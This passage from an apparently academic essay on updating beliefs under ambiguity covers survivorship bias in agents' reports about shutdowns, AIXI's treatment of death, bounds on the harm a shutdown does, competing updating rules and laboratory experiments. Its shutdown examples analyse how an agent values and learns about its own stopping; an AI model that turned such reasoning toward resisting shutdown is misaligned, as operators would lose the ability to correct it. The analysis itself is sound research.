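Reports can mislead even if each one is accurate. Suppose many agents pool the reports they read after their restarts. 60% of shutdowns go well, and the operators restart the agent after 90% of those, but after only 30% of the shutdowns that go badly. The agents then have reports on 66% of all shutdowns, and 82% of these reports describe shutdowns that went well. More reports will make the 82% estimate more precise, but will not bring it closer to 60%. If the agents learn that 34% of shutdowns had no restart, they can at least work out that between 54% and 88% of all shutdowns went well.

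Survival also affects what an agent believes about the risk of shutdown. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but is not computable. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent will die and never observe or do anything again. They prove that AIXI's estimate of this probability goes to zero as it continues to survive, even if the true risk does not.

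Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it faces a 5% risk of permanent shutdown every day or no risk at all. Each day it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.95, so after 100 days it thinks there is only a 0.6% chance that it is in that environment. If 1,000 such agents start in each environment, all those in the safe one survive the 100 days, along with about six in the risky one. Nearly all the survivors are therefore correct in believing they are safe, but those six are badly wrong. Their experience can't correct them, because the only event that would count against the safe hypothesis is the shutdown that ends their learning.

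Giving the agent a set of priors doesn't prevent this. If the initial odds of the risky environment range from 1:5 to 5:1, the highest probability the agent assigns to it after 100 days is still only about 3%. The agent's ambiguity fades even when it settles on a false answer.

Beliefs about actions the agent never takes can last, though. In another example from Martin and colleagues, the agent avoids jumping off a cliff. Its experience is the same whether the jump would be fatal or harmless, so it never learns which is true. If it had a set of priors about the jump, that set would stay as wide as it started.

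These results concern whether the agent will stop, but the agent also needs a way to value what comes afterwards. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI treats death as equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. A version of AIXI that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. The value of zero comes from a convention about rewards, not from evidence about what happens after death. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also interprets missing probability as the agent ceasing to exist.

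Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible futures. In their example, one action always earns a reward of 1. The other earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

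Repeating the first action is worth 1, and repeating the second is worth 2/3 if missing predictions mean death. If missing predictions mean ignorance and every reward must be 1 or 2, the second action is worth at least 4/3, so the agent should choose it. If a reward of 0 is also possible, the second action's value lies between 2/3 and 2, and a unanimity agent cannot rank the two actions. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing predictions tend to coincide with death, and they add that ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst.

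### How often does a shutdown do harm?

Suppose the agent learns everything an experiment could show. Over a very large number of weeks, the operators choose by lottery whether to run the agent or shut it down, and they report every result accurately. They find that 70% of weeks are good when the agent runs and 60% when it is off. Shutdowns therefore lower the share of good weeks by 10 percentage points. But the agent still can't tell how often a shutdown spoils a week that would otherwise have been good, because shutdowns may also save some weeks that the agent would have spoiled.

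| Type of week | Least harm | Independent outcomes | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good either way | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| Good only if the agent runs | 10% | 28% | 40% |
| Good only if it is off | 0% | 18% | 30% |
| Bad either way | 30% | 12% | 0% |

All three columns give 70% good weeks with the agent running and 60% with it off, so no experiment of this kind can distinguish them. If $p_{\text{run}}$ and $p_{\text{off}}$ are these two shares, the share *h* of weeks that a shutdown spoils satisfies

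$$\max(0,\;p_{\text{run}}-p_{\text{off}})\;\le\;h\;\le\;\min(p_{\text{run}},\;1-p_{\text{off}})$$

Here *h* lies between 10% and 40%. These limits are called Fréchet bounds. Kallus proves that even unlimited data cannot determine such a share unless, in each observable type of case where the choice matters, at least one option has a certain outcome.

More detailed data can still narrow the bounds. Suppose half the weeks are quiet and half are busy. In quiet weeks, 80% are good with the agent running and 90% with it off. In busy weeks, the figures are 60% and 30%. The overall shares are again 70% and 60%, but bounding *h* separately for each type of week and averaging the results puts it between 15% and 35%.

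Records of the operators' own decisions can also be informative when combined with an experiment, as Tian and Pearl show. Suppose that before the lottery, the operators used their judgement and shut the agent down in half the weeks. Of the weeks when it ran, 90% were good, and of the weeks when it was shut down, 80% were good, so 85% were good overall. Constant shutdown would have produced only 60%, so in at least 25% of weeks the operators let the agent run and a shutdown would have done harm. This raises the lower bound on *h* from 10% to 25%. Monotonicity, the assumption that running never spoils a week, would have made *h* exactly 10%, but it fails here. If it held, constant running would have produced at least as many good weeks as the operators' choices did, but it produced only 70% against their 85%.

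### Does the agent need to know?

An agent that cares only about how weeks turn out doesn't need to know *h*, because it can compare running with shutdown using the figures of 70% and 60%. Any ambiguity it has about these figures depends on what people have tested, what they have told it and which assumptions it accepts. A lottery, honest records and enough similarity between past and future shutdowns would remove the ambiguity.

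The remaining ambiguity about *h* matters to an agent that treats causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) studies this preference in medicine, where "do no harm" makes killing a patient worse than withholding a treatment that would have saved one. The paper shows that this preference makes the expected utility of a decision unidentifiable.

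Suppose a good week is worth 1 and running the agent costs 0.2. Running is then worth 0.5 and shutdown 0.6. If the agent also subtracts 0.5 for every week that a shutdown spoils, shutdown is worth between 0.40 and 0.55. A unanimity agent that considers every possible value of *h* then has a preference gap that no experiment of this kind can close. A sweetening closes the gap if it adds more than 0.10 to shutdown or more than 0.05 to running.

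The gap exists only if the agent treats the two kinds of harm differently. If the agent also subtracts 0.5 for every week that running spoils, shutdown is better by 0.05 whatever *h* is. The share of weeks that shutdown spoils always exceeds the share that running spoils by 10 percentage points, so the unknown part cancels. Koch and Imai (2025) prove the general result in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. Even if the choice of treatment is as good as random, the expected loss is identifiable only if the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a single potential outcome. With two options, any such loss ranks decisions the same way as some ordinary loss that depends only on what actually happens.

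Some statisticians doubt that anyone should have the other kind of preference, which compares outcomes that cannot both occur. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) contrasts it with an interventionist notion of harm, which requires no such comparison. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses an objection by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil based on Russian roulette. The player must choose between a one-in-six and a one-in-seven chance of death. He scores 1 if he takes the greater risk and survives when the smaller would have killed him, but only 0.5 if he takes the smaller risk and survives when the greater would have killed him. If the two outcomes are independent, the greater risk has the higher expected score, 5/42 against 3/42.

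Koch and colleagues reply that the same weights can be reasonable in other cases, such as for a judge who cares more about avoiding needless bail than about preventing another offence. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility when the preferences apply to complete sets of potential outcomes. The preferences can be circular if one looks only at the outcomes that actually occur. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) gives this as a reason not to rank treatments by counterfactual harm when there are more than two possible outcomes. A circle needs at least three options, so it can't arise if the operators can only run the agent or shut it down, but it could if they can also run it with fewer permissions.

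## Does the persistence come from the evidence or from the updating rule?

An agent that has only seen weeks when it was running can't learn how shutdowns turn out, whatever updating rule it uses. But some updating rules can preserve ambiguity even when the agent's data are enough to resolve it, and others remove ambiguity without support from the data.

### One report from an unreliable device

Tang (2020), in *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, describes a fair coin toss that the agent doesn't see. The agent receives a report of "heads" or "tails", which is right if a ball drawn from an urn is red and wrong if it is blue. The urn holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions.

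Before the report, the probability of tails is one half. If the report is "tails", the coin shows tails exactly when the ball was red, so under prior-by-prior updating the probability of tails becomes the share of red balls. If the report is "heads", it becomes the share of blue balls. Either share could be anything from 0 to 1, which makes this an extreme case of dilation. Whichever report it gets, a unanimity agent can no longer rank a ticket on tails against any sure sum from 0 to 1, and it knew in advance that this would happen.

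The maximum-likelihood updating rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1991) defined for sets of priors in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* doesn't remove the ambiguity here. With a fair coin, each report has probability one half for every composition of the urn, so the agent has no reason to discard any of them.

Tang proposes a different rule, conditional maximum likelihood, for agents with one prior over the states but several likelihoods. For each state *s*, the agent uses the likelihood ℓ that makes the signal *r* most probable in that state:

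$$P(s\mid r)=\frac{P(s)\,\max_{\ell}\ell(r\mid s)}{\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\max_{\ell}\ell(r\mid s')}$$

The report "tails" is most probable with all red balls if the coin shows tails, and with all blue balls if it shows heads. Both likelihoods are then 1, so the probability of tails stays at one half. No single urn fits both assumptions, and Tang points out that the resulting probability may lie outside the range that prior-by-prior updating produces.

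The rules differ more if the coin is biased. Suppose it lands tails 60% of the time and the report is right with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Updating rule | Probability of tails after either report |
|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | 0.14 to 0.93 |
| Likelihood-ratio test with α = 0.9 | 0.70 to 0.93 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.93 |
| Tang's rule | 0.60 |

The report "tails" is most probable if reports are right 90% of the time, since tails is the more common result. The report "heads" is most probable if they are right only 10% of the time. A maximum-likelihood agent therefore trusts the first report and reads the second as meaning tails, so it becomes 93% sure of tails in both cases. The agent has no ambiguity left, but it has learned nothing about the coin, because it could have predicted this conclusion before the toss.

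### Between keeping everything and keeping the best

Several rules lie between prior-by-prior and maximum-likelihood updating. Kovach (2021), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, gives axioms for a likelihood-ratio test whose threshold may depend on the event. Epstein and Schneider's test is the case with a constant threshold. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, shrinks the whole set of priors towards its most likely members before applying Bayes' rule. In Hill's (2022) *Updating confidence in beliefs*, the agent gives up the beliefs it is least confident in.

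An intermediate rule can lead to a preference that neither extreme produces. In Kovach's example, an urn holds red, blue and yellow balls, and an agent learns that the ball drawn isn't yellow. Its set consists of three priors and all their mixtures:

| Prior | Red | Blue | Yellow | Red, given not yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
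| Third | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Prior-by-prior updating gives red a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, so a maxmin agent is indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the first prior, and the agent is again indifferent. With a threshold of one half, the agent discards the third prior, which gave "not yellow" a probability of 0.4, along with the mixtures closest to it. The probability of red is then between 0.30 and 0.75, so the agent prefers to bet on red.

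A threshold can also make the order of the evidence matter. If an agent discards a prior after early news, later news that supports that prior cannot bring it back. Kovach shows that prior-by-prior updating is the only rule in this family that is guaranteed to avoid the problem. Epstein and Schneider's agent reduces it by repeating the test on the whole sample after every signal. Tang's rule gives the same result whatever order independent signals arrive in.

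Prior-by-prior, threshold and maximum-likelihood updating all give the same result if the set of priors is rectangular with respect to the information the agent will receive. Roughly, this means that any probability the set contains for a signal can be paired with any conditional belief it contains after that signal. Observing the signal then gives the agent no reason to favor one conditional belief over another, because each is paired with the same probabilities for that signal.

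Daniel Heyen found an anomaly in Epstein and Schneider's model, where discarding theories can lead even a cautious maxmin agent to prefer a bet on an ambiguous urn to the same bet on a risky one. Suppose the agent draws one white ball from the risky five-ball urn and one from the first of the changing urns. In the risky urn, the probability that the coin ball is black falls from one half to 2/5. For the changing urn, a maximum-likelihood agent assumes that only one of the other four balls was black, because this makes a white draw most probable. The draw is then weaker evidence about the coin ball, so the probability that it is black falls only to 3/7. The agent therefore prefers to bet on a black coin ball in the ambiguous urn. The same happens after one draw with any α above 5/7, and after a long run of white draws with a more lenient test.

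### Many signals with the same mean

In these examples the agent saw only one signal. With unlimited data, the choice of updating rule can determine whether any ambiguity remains. *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information* (Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang, 2025) studies an agent that doesn't know how precise its sources are. Suppose the agent wants to estimate a quantity θ from independent, normally distributed signals with mean θ. It knows only that each signal's standard deviation lies between 1 and 2, and that this may differ from signal to signal.

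A theory in this case is a list of standard deviations, one for each signal. Under any such theory, the agent's estimate after many signals is close to a weighted average:

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

A signal with a standard deviation of 1 gets four times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 2. An agent that updates prior by prior keeps every possible list of the signals' standard deviations, including one in which all the high signals are precise and all the low ones imprecise. As the data accumulate, the agent becomes certain of one value under each list, but the values differ between lists. Reshidi and colleagues prove that these values cover a whole interval.

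We can calculate the interval if the true θ is 0 and every signal really has a standard deviation of 1. Let *m* be the upper end. Giving a signal more weight raises the average only if the signal is above it, so the most extreme theory gives weight 1 to signals above *m* and weight 1/4 to signals below. For a standard normal distribution with density φ and distribution function Φ, the signals above *m* contribute φ(*m*) to the weighted sum and those below contribute −φ(*m*)/4. The total weight per signal is 1 − Φ(*m*) + Φ(*m*)/4. Therefore

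$$m=\frac{0.75\,\varphi(m)}{1-0.75\,\Phi(m)}$$

The solution is about 0.549. At this value, the numerator is about 0.257 and the denominator about 0.469, and their ratio is again 0.549. By symmetry, the lower end is −0.549. The width of the interval depends on how imprecise the agent thinks a signal could be:

| Largest standard deviation allowed | Limits of the agent's estimates |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.08 to 0.08 |
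| 1.5 | −0.32 to 0.32 |
| 2 | −0.55 to 0.55 |
| 3 | −0.86 to 0.86 |

If θ is the value of a contract and agents allow standard deviations up to 2, a unanimity agent can never rank the contract against a sure sum within 0.55 of its true value. A maxmin agent must choose an estimate, and Reshidi and colleagues find that its long-run estimate is generically wrong. Suppose in this example that overestimating θ causes three times the loss of underestimating it by the same amount. Even after a billion signals, the agent minimises its largest possible loss by choosing an estimate 0.27 below the true value, a quarter of the way up the interval.

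### Why the plain average does better

The evidence in this example determines θ. Every signal has the same mean, so the average of the signals converges to that mean, whatever their standard deviations. After 10,000 signals, the standard error of this average is at most 0.02. In *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, Cheng uses this argument to show that an agent relying on the sample mean finds the true state with probability one. The ambiguity that survives under prior-by-prior updating therefore comes from the updating rule.

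The rule fails even though every theory would succeed on its own. If the agent chose one list of standard deviations before seeing any data, its weights would not depend on which signals turned out high or low, and the weighted average would converge to θ, just as the plain average does. But the set contains so many lists that, after any sample, one of them will happen to assign high precision to the high signals. Prior-by-prior updating treats this list the same as all the others. After 100 typical signals, the list that produces the upper end of the range makes the data billions of times less probable than the true list does.

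Rules that use the likelihood avoid the problem here. For any candidate value of θ, the best-fitting theory is the one in which signals near the candidate are precise and distant signals are imprecise. The fit is best when the candidate is at the centre of the signals, so both the likelihood-ratio test and Tang's rule lead to the true θ.

The plain average wouldn't be enough to identify θ if the signals' means were also ambiguous. Suppose each signal's mean may differ from θ by up to 0.2. If the average settles at 5, θ may be 5 with unbiased signals, or 4.8 with signals that are all 0.2 too high. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so no updating rule can distinguish them, and θ could be anything from 4.8 to 5.2. Cheng notes that the corresponding long-run result for prior-by-prior updating is unknown.

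Cheng's own method also leaves ambiguity in a model of coin tosses that he adapts from Walley. The probability of heads on toss *i* is (1 − δ)θ + δψ<sub>*i*</sub>, where θ is the same for every toss and ψ<sub>*i*</sub> can be any number from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.4 and 60% of the tosses are heads, θ could be 1/3 with every ψ<sub>*i*</sub> equal to 1, or θ could be 1 with every ψ<sub>*i*</sub> equal to 0. Cheng's agent keeps both possibilities, so the next toss has a probability of heads between 0.2 and 1. Epstein and Schneider's agent would settle on a θ of about 0.73 and an interval of 0.44 to 0.84. That interval is half as wide, but it excludes values that the data don't rule out.

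### Learning from people who copy

Cheng mentions two applications of similar settings to social learning, one by Reshidi and colleagues and one by Chen (2026). A simple example illustrates how ambiguity about other people's signals can start an information cascade, in which people ignore their own information and copy earlier choices.

Suppose people choose in turn between *A* and *B*, which are equally likely to be the better option. Each person sees the earlier choices and has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. She knows how accurate her own signal is, but knows only that other people's signals are right between 50% and 90% of the time. The first person chooses *A*. The second person's signal favours *B*, and if she updates prior by prior, the probability that *A* is better lies between 0.30 and 0.79. The lowest probability that *A* is better is therefore 0.30, and the lowest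 probability that *B* is better is 0.21. A maxmin agent compares these worst cases and chooses *A* against her own signal. Everyone after her has at least as much reason to choose *A*, so the whole group copies the first person, who is wrong 30% of the time.

Cascades also happen without ambiguity. Suppose everyone knows that each signal is right 70% of the time and follows their own signal when the evidence is balanced. A cascade then begins once one option is two choices ahead, and the group copies the wrong option only about 16% of the time. With or without ambiguity, choices made after a cascade begins contain no new information, so switching to a better updating rule then wouldn't help. If people reported their signals instead of only their choices, the group could identify the better option, because about 70% of the signals would favour it.

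### When a rule discards the truth

A rule that leaves less ambiguity can still be worse. Take again Cheng's streaming service, where the probability of liking a film is either one third for every user or some mix of 0.6 and 1 across users. Suppose the first possibility is true, and one user in three likes the film. For every three users, the true theory gives the observed responses a probability of

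$$\tfrac13\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac23\approx0.148$$

A rival theory assigns probability 1 to each user who turned out to like the film and 0.6 to each who didn't. It gives the same responses a probability of 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The rival fits each group of three only 8% better than the truth, but after 300 users it fits about 2,200 times as well. Maximum-likelihood updating therefore discards the true theory, and so does a likelihood-ratio test with α = 0.1 after about 90 users. Under Tang's rule, the service also becomes certain that it isn't in the one-third case.

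This mistake can change the service's decision. Suppose it can promote the film heavily, which earns 2 for each user who likes it and −1 for each who doesn't, or mildly, which earns 1/2 for each user who likes it and 0 for each who doesn't. Before any data, a maxmin service compares the options at the worst probability, one third. Heavy promotion is worth 0 and mild promotion 1/6, so it promotes the film mildly. Once it has discarded the truth, its worst probability is 0.6, at which heavy promotion is worth 0.8 and mild promotion 0.3. It switches to heavy promotion and earns 0 on average, less than the 1/6 it would have earned by ignoring the data. A unanimity service would go from having no preference between the options to preferring the wrong one.

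Prior-by-prior updating never rules out the true theory here, but it makes the data useless because the users' responses are independent in every theory. The range for the next user stays at one third to 1, so a maxmin service promotes the film mildly even when heavy promotion would earn more.

Cheng proposes keeping every process whose average probability over the sample is close to the observed share. By the law of large numbers, the true process will eventually stay in the set with probability one. For finite samples, Cheng keeps every process whose average falls inside an ordinary confidence interval for the share. In large samples, this excludes the true process no more often than the confidence level allows. The service promotes the film mildly if the share settles near one third and heavily if it settles at 0.6 or above.

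### Can data improve every decision?

Keeping the truth in the set doesn't guarantee that a maxmin agent will decide better. Suppose the service must either recommend the film or remove it. Recommending it earns 1 if the user likes it and −1 if the user dislikes it. Removing it earns 0 if the user would have liked it and 1 if not. Without data, the worst-case expected payoff is −1/3 for recommending the film and 0 for removing it, so the service removes it.

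Now suppose the true probability that each user likes the film is 0.6. The service observes that 60% of users like it and correctly rules out a probability of one third, but it still allows that the next user's probability could be 1. The worst case for including the film has risen to 0.2, while the worst case for removing it is still 0. The service therefore includes the film, although under the true process including it is worth 0.2 and removing it would be worth 0.4.

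Cheng proves that keeping the truth in the revised set is enough to guarantee an improvement over ignoring the data when all the options do better under the same conditions, as with the two kinds of promotion. These problems include every choice between one uncertain option and a sure payoff. But a revised set guarantees an improvement in *every* decision problem only if the agent can effectively identify the true process. When several processes fit the same data but imply different futures, no revised set can guarantee an improvement in every problem under all of them.

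These results concern maxmin agents. A unanimity agent whose set contains the truth can't make the service's second mistake, because the true probability has to support any preference it forms. It would instead have no preference between including and removing the film. Discarding theories without good reason is therefore especially risky for such an agent, because doing so can replace a preference gap with a false preference.

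Cheng judges rules by the payoffs they produce under the true process, not by whether they satisfy appealing axioms. He relates this approach to work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, who also use an objective measure to evaluate how well agents learn from misspecified models. On that measure, a rule can be inefficient even if it eventually leads agents to the truth.

### A source that may be worthless

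In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) measure how much such caution harms an agent that is learning which of two states is true. Each signal is right with a fixed but unknown probability between 0.5 and 1. An agent that updates prior by prior never discards the theory that the signals are worthless, so even after 1,000 signals, of which 600 favour the first state, it still allows that the probability of that state is one half. A maxmin agent that plans for the worst source would likewise ignore the data. Yet worthless signals would rarely produce such a majority, so the data are strong evidence that the source is informative.

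Che and colleagues instead have the agent minimise regret, the expected loss compared with someone who knows how reliable the signals are. Suppose the agent sees one signal for the first state. If signals are always right, it should give that state a probability of 1, and if they are worthless, the probability should stay at 1/2. The agent's best compromise is 3/4, which is 1/4 away from both. This rule produces a single probability after any sample, so the agent has no belief-based preference gaps.

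With more data, the worst source for this agent is sometimes worthless and sometimes barely informative. The informative version beats chance by roughly 0.8/√*n* for *n* signals, so with 10,000 signals it is right about 50.8% of the time. Because the source becomes less reliable as the planned sample grows, the agent's regret never falls to zero in this worst case. If the source's reliability is instead fixed at 60%, the agent does learn the state, though more slowly than someone who knows that figure. In large samples, the agent's error shrinks roughly like $e^{-0.64\sqrt n}$, while the informed person's shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-0.02n}$, apart from constant factors. Quadrupling a large sample therefore only doubles the exponent for the cautious agent.

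### How to tell the two sources apart

Lasting ambiguity comes from the evidence if the agent's question is only partially identified, meaning that two different answers are compatible with the same distribution of the data. If some procedure finds the right answer with probability one under every process the agent allows, any ambiguity that remains comes from the updating rule. The plain average of the signals is such a procedure when they all have the same mean.

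This test should be applied to the question rather than to the whole process. The streaming service can find out which of its two cases holds even if it can never identify the process.

The test can also show that a rule removes too much ambiguity. When 60% of the balls from the changing urns are black, the draws can have the same distribution whichever colour the coin ball is, so the evidence cannot determine its colour. An agent who updates with the likelihood-ratio test nevertheless becomes certain that it is black.

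| Question | Left open by the evidence | Prior-by-prior | Likelihood-ratio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common mean of the signals, when it is really 0 | 0 | −0.55 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Probability that the next ball is black, after a share of 60% | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Probability that the next user likes the film, when it is really one third | 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |

The second column depends on what the agent assumes about the process. The common mean, for instance, is certain only because the agent assumes that no signal is biased.

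## How do people update on signals of unknown quality?

Economists have used laboratory experiments to study how people update on signals of unknown quality. In most of them, the experimenter controls the contents of urns and infers a subject's beliefs from her bets. Ambiguity complicates this inference, because the value a subject puts on a bet depends both on how likely she thinks she is to win and on how much she dislikes not knowing the odds.

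### Separating beliefs from attitudes

Suppose a subject can bet on drawing a black ball from an urn of unknown composition. Her matching probability is the known chance of the same prize that she finds just as good as the bet. It rises from 0.40 to 0.55 after she sees a sample of mostly black balls. She may now think black is more likely, or she may mind the remaining ambiguity less.

The experimenter can also ask her how likely black is. If she says 0.50 before the sample and 0.58 after it, the gap between her belief and her lower matching probability fell from 0.10 to 0.03. The change in her belief accounts for 0.08 of the 0.15 rise in her matching probability, and the change in her attitude accounts for the other 0.07. Abdellaoui, Hill and colleagues elicited beliefs and matching probabilities separately for this reason in *Learning under Ambiguity: An Experimental Investigation* (2025).

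Another method uses bets on both colours. A person's probabilities for black and red must add up to one, so if both matching probabilities are 0.40, the shortfall of 0.20 is a sign of ambiguity aversion. *Learning under ambiguity: An experiment using initial public offerings on a stock market* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013) corrects its estimates of people's beliefs for their attitudes to ambiguity, which it divides into pessimism and likelihood insensitivity. Pessimism lowers the value of every bet, while likelihood insensitivity makes people treat likely and unlikely events too much alike.

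The shortfall can shrink without a change in attitude. A maxmin subject whose priors for black run from 0.3 to 0.7 has a shortfall of 0.4, the width of her set of priors. If more draws narrow that set, her shortfall gets smaller even though she is as cautious as before.

### A signal that may be strong or weak

Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, tested how people respond when they do not know how informative a signal is. An urn held ten balls, equally likely to be nine red and one black or one red and nine black. Subjects chose a colour to bet on for a $20 prize and gave their matching probability. They then saw a ball drawn from a second urn, which contained the same ten balls plus equal numbers of extra red and black ones.

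For the control group, the experimenters added five balls of each colour, so the signal matched the majority colour of the first urn 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of winning is then 0.66 after a favourable signal and 0.34 after an unfavourable one. The other group knew only that the experimenters had added either no balls or 45 of each colour, so the signal's accuracy was either 90% or 54%. If it was 90%, the chance of winning is 0.82 after a favourable signal and 0.18 after an unfavourable one. If it was 54%, the chances are 0.53 and 0.47.

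A Bayesian's probabilities after good news and after bad news must average one half, whatever she believes about the extra balls. They are 0.53 and 0.47 if she is sure the signal is weak, and 0.82 and 0.18 if she is sure it is strong. A maxmin subject who updates prior by prior treats good news as weak and bad news as strong, so her probabilities are 0.53 and 0.18, which average only 0.36. The experimenters can therefore detect a subject's attitude to the signal without knowing how accurate she believes it is.

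They recruited 154 people in Toronto and analysed 129, leaving out those whose answers seemed confused. The table compares the average of each subject's two later answers with her first answer, and counts differences of up to 0.025 as no difference.

| Average of the later answers | Known accuracy (60 subjects) | Unknown accuracy (69 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Below the first answer | 20% | 32% |
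| About the same | 50% | 32% |
| Above the first answer | 30% | 36% |

Not knowing the signals' accuracy lowered the share of approximately Bayesian subjects by 18 percentage points, a difference significant at the 5% level in one-sided tests. Two thirds of the drop came from subjects whose later answers were too low, as aversion to ambiguous signals would predict. But slightly more subjects in the same group gave later answers that were too high than too low, so aversion was not the typical response.

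The answers after bad news fit the maxmin rule even less well. If both signal urns are equally likely, the probability after an unfavourable signal should be about 0.32. A maxmin subject would answer 0.18, but 64 of the 69 subjects answered clearly above 0.32 and only two clearly below it. Most subjects also reacted too weakly to good news. Epstein and Halevy point out that both reactions make sense for someone who thinks the signal is probably the weak one.

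Some of the errors may come from difficulty combining probabilities across several stages. Even the first bet was a compound lottery, in which one random draw set the composition and another picked the ball. Its chance of winning was one half, but 45% of subjects valued it at less than 0.475. Among those who valued it about correctly, 70% were approximately Bayesian when they knew the signal's accuracy and 50% when they did not. Among the others, the figures were 30% and 16%. Both groups made more errors when they did not know the accuracy, but subjects who misjudged the compound lottery made many errors even when they knew it.

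### Messages that may be false

In *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) ran an experiment much like Tang's example of the coin and the unreliable report. Subjects bet $20 on the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each colour. A computer then reported the ball's colour, but whether the report was true depended on a chip drawn from a bag of 100 chips in two colours, in unknown proportions. Subjects valued the bet both without a report and after one.

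Here too, prior-by-prior and maximum-likelihood updating both imply dilation after any message. If a maxmin subject thinks the probability that a message is right is between 0.2 and 0.8, and her utility equals money, any message lowers her value for the bet from $10 to $4.

The experimenters measured each subject's attitude to ambiguity with an ordinary bet on an urn of unknown composition. Of the 89 Princeton undergraduates in the analysis, 35 were ambiguity-averse, 37 neutral and 17 ambiguity-seeking.

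| Value of the bet after a message | Averse | Neutral | Seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Unchanged | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Higher | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Average change | −$0.56 | +$0.60 | +$2.20 |

The median averse subject valued a bet on the unknown urn at $2.50 less than the same bet on the known one. If she were equally unsure about the bag of chips, the message should have lowered her value by the same $2.50, but the median change was zero. With two outliers excluded, the more averse subjects did not reduce their values more than the less averse ones.

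Errors in the first valuation are unlikely to explain this, because they would make the data look more like dilation. A subject who mistakenly values the known urn too highly looks more ambiguity-averse than she is, and her value then appears to fall after the message. Such errors could, however, exaggerate the increase among the 17 ambiguity-seeking subjects, since someone who first states too low a value looks ambiguity-seeking and then appears to raise it. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023) report the same overall pattern in the published version, *Ambiguous information and dilation*.

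One explanation is that averse subjects ignore messages that could only hurt them. Another is that they follow a plan they would have chosen in advance. Before any message arrives, an averse subject can plan to bet on the same colour regardless of the message, which gives her a known one-half chance of winning. If she sticks to this plan, the message doesn't change the value of her bet. A seeking subject would rather choose her colour based on the message, because her chance of winning then depends on the unknown bag.

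Tang presents conditional maximum likelihood as a rule that fits such experiments. Here it keeps the probability at one half for every subject, so it cannot explain why the ambiguity-seeking subjects raised their values.

The messages had different effects when the urn itself was unknown. Among ambiguity-averse subjects, 34% raised their values and 17% lowered them, while 59% of ambiguity-seeking subjects lowered theirs. The theories make no firm prediction here, because a message can widen or narrow the set depending on which combinations of urn and bag the subject considers possible.

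### Good news, bad news and the subject's own prior

In *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, Liang compared how people react to sources of uncertain accuracy and sources of known, medium accuracy. If a source is equally likely to be right 90% or 50% of the time, and the two states are equally likely, a Bayesian should treat it like a source that is right 70% of the time. Liang's subjects reacted less to the uncertain sources, especially when the news was good. He found a similar pattern in how stock prices respond to earnings forecasts from analysts with no record of earlier forecasts.

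In a market experiment, *Information Ambiguity, Market Institutions, and Asset Prices*, Bao, Duffy and Zhu tested the prediction that prices react too little to ambiguous good news and too much to ambiguous bad news. They found this asymmetry, most strongly in individual prediction markets and less in markets where all trades take place at a single price. Subjects in Liang's experiment and in Epstein and Halevy's also reacted too little to good news but did not overreact to bad news.

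It is also unclear whether people who avoid ambiguous bets are the ones who react differently to ambiguous signals. In his 2020 thesis, Liang found no correlation between the two. Shishkin and Ortoleva report that Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) did find a relation in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, and that subjects reacted to ambiguous messages much as they did to messages whose reliability was a compound lottery. If Liang is right, a person's choices between Ellsberg's urns do not predict how she will treat a source of unknown reliability.

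People can also react too strongly. Moreno and Rosokha (2016), in *Learning Under Compound Risk vs. Learning Under Ambiguity*, estimated subjects' beliefs as they saw a series of draws with replacement from an urn. Subjects gave new draws too much weight when the urn was ambiguous, but were essentially Bayesian when it was a compound lottery. This need not conflict with the weak reactions in the other experiments, because these subjects knew how a draw related to the urn, and the ambiguity was about the urn's composition. Someone without a firm prior has little to weigh against a new draw, whereas someone who does not know a signal's accuracy has a reason to discount it.

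### Which rule do people use?

In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) directly tested how people combine conflicting interpretations of a signal. They gave participants two models that could have produced the signal, chose one at random as the true model, and asked for the probability of an unknown state. They also told participants what each model implied, so mistakes in applying Bayes' rule within a model would not affect the answers.

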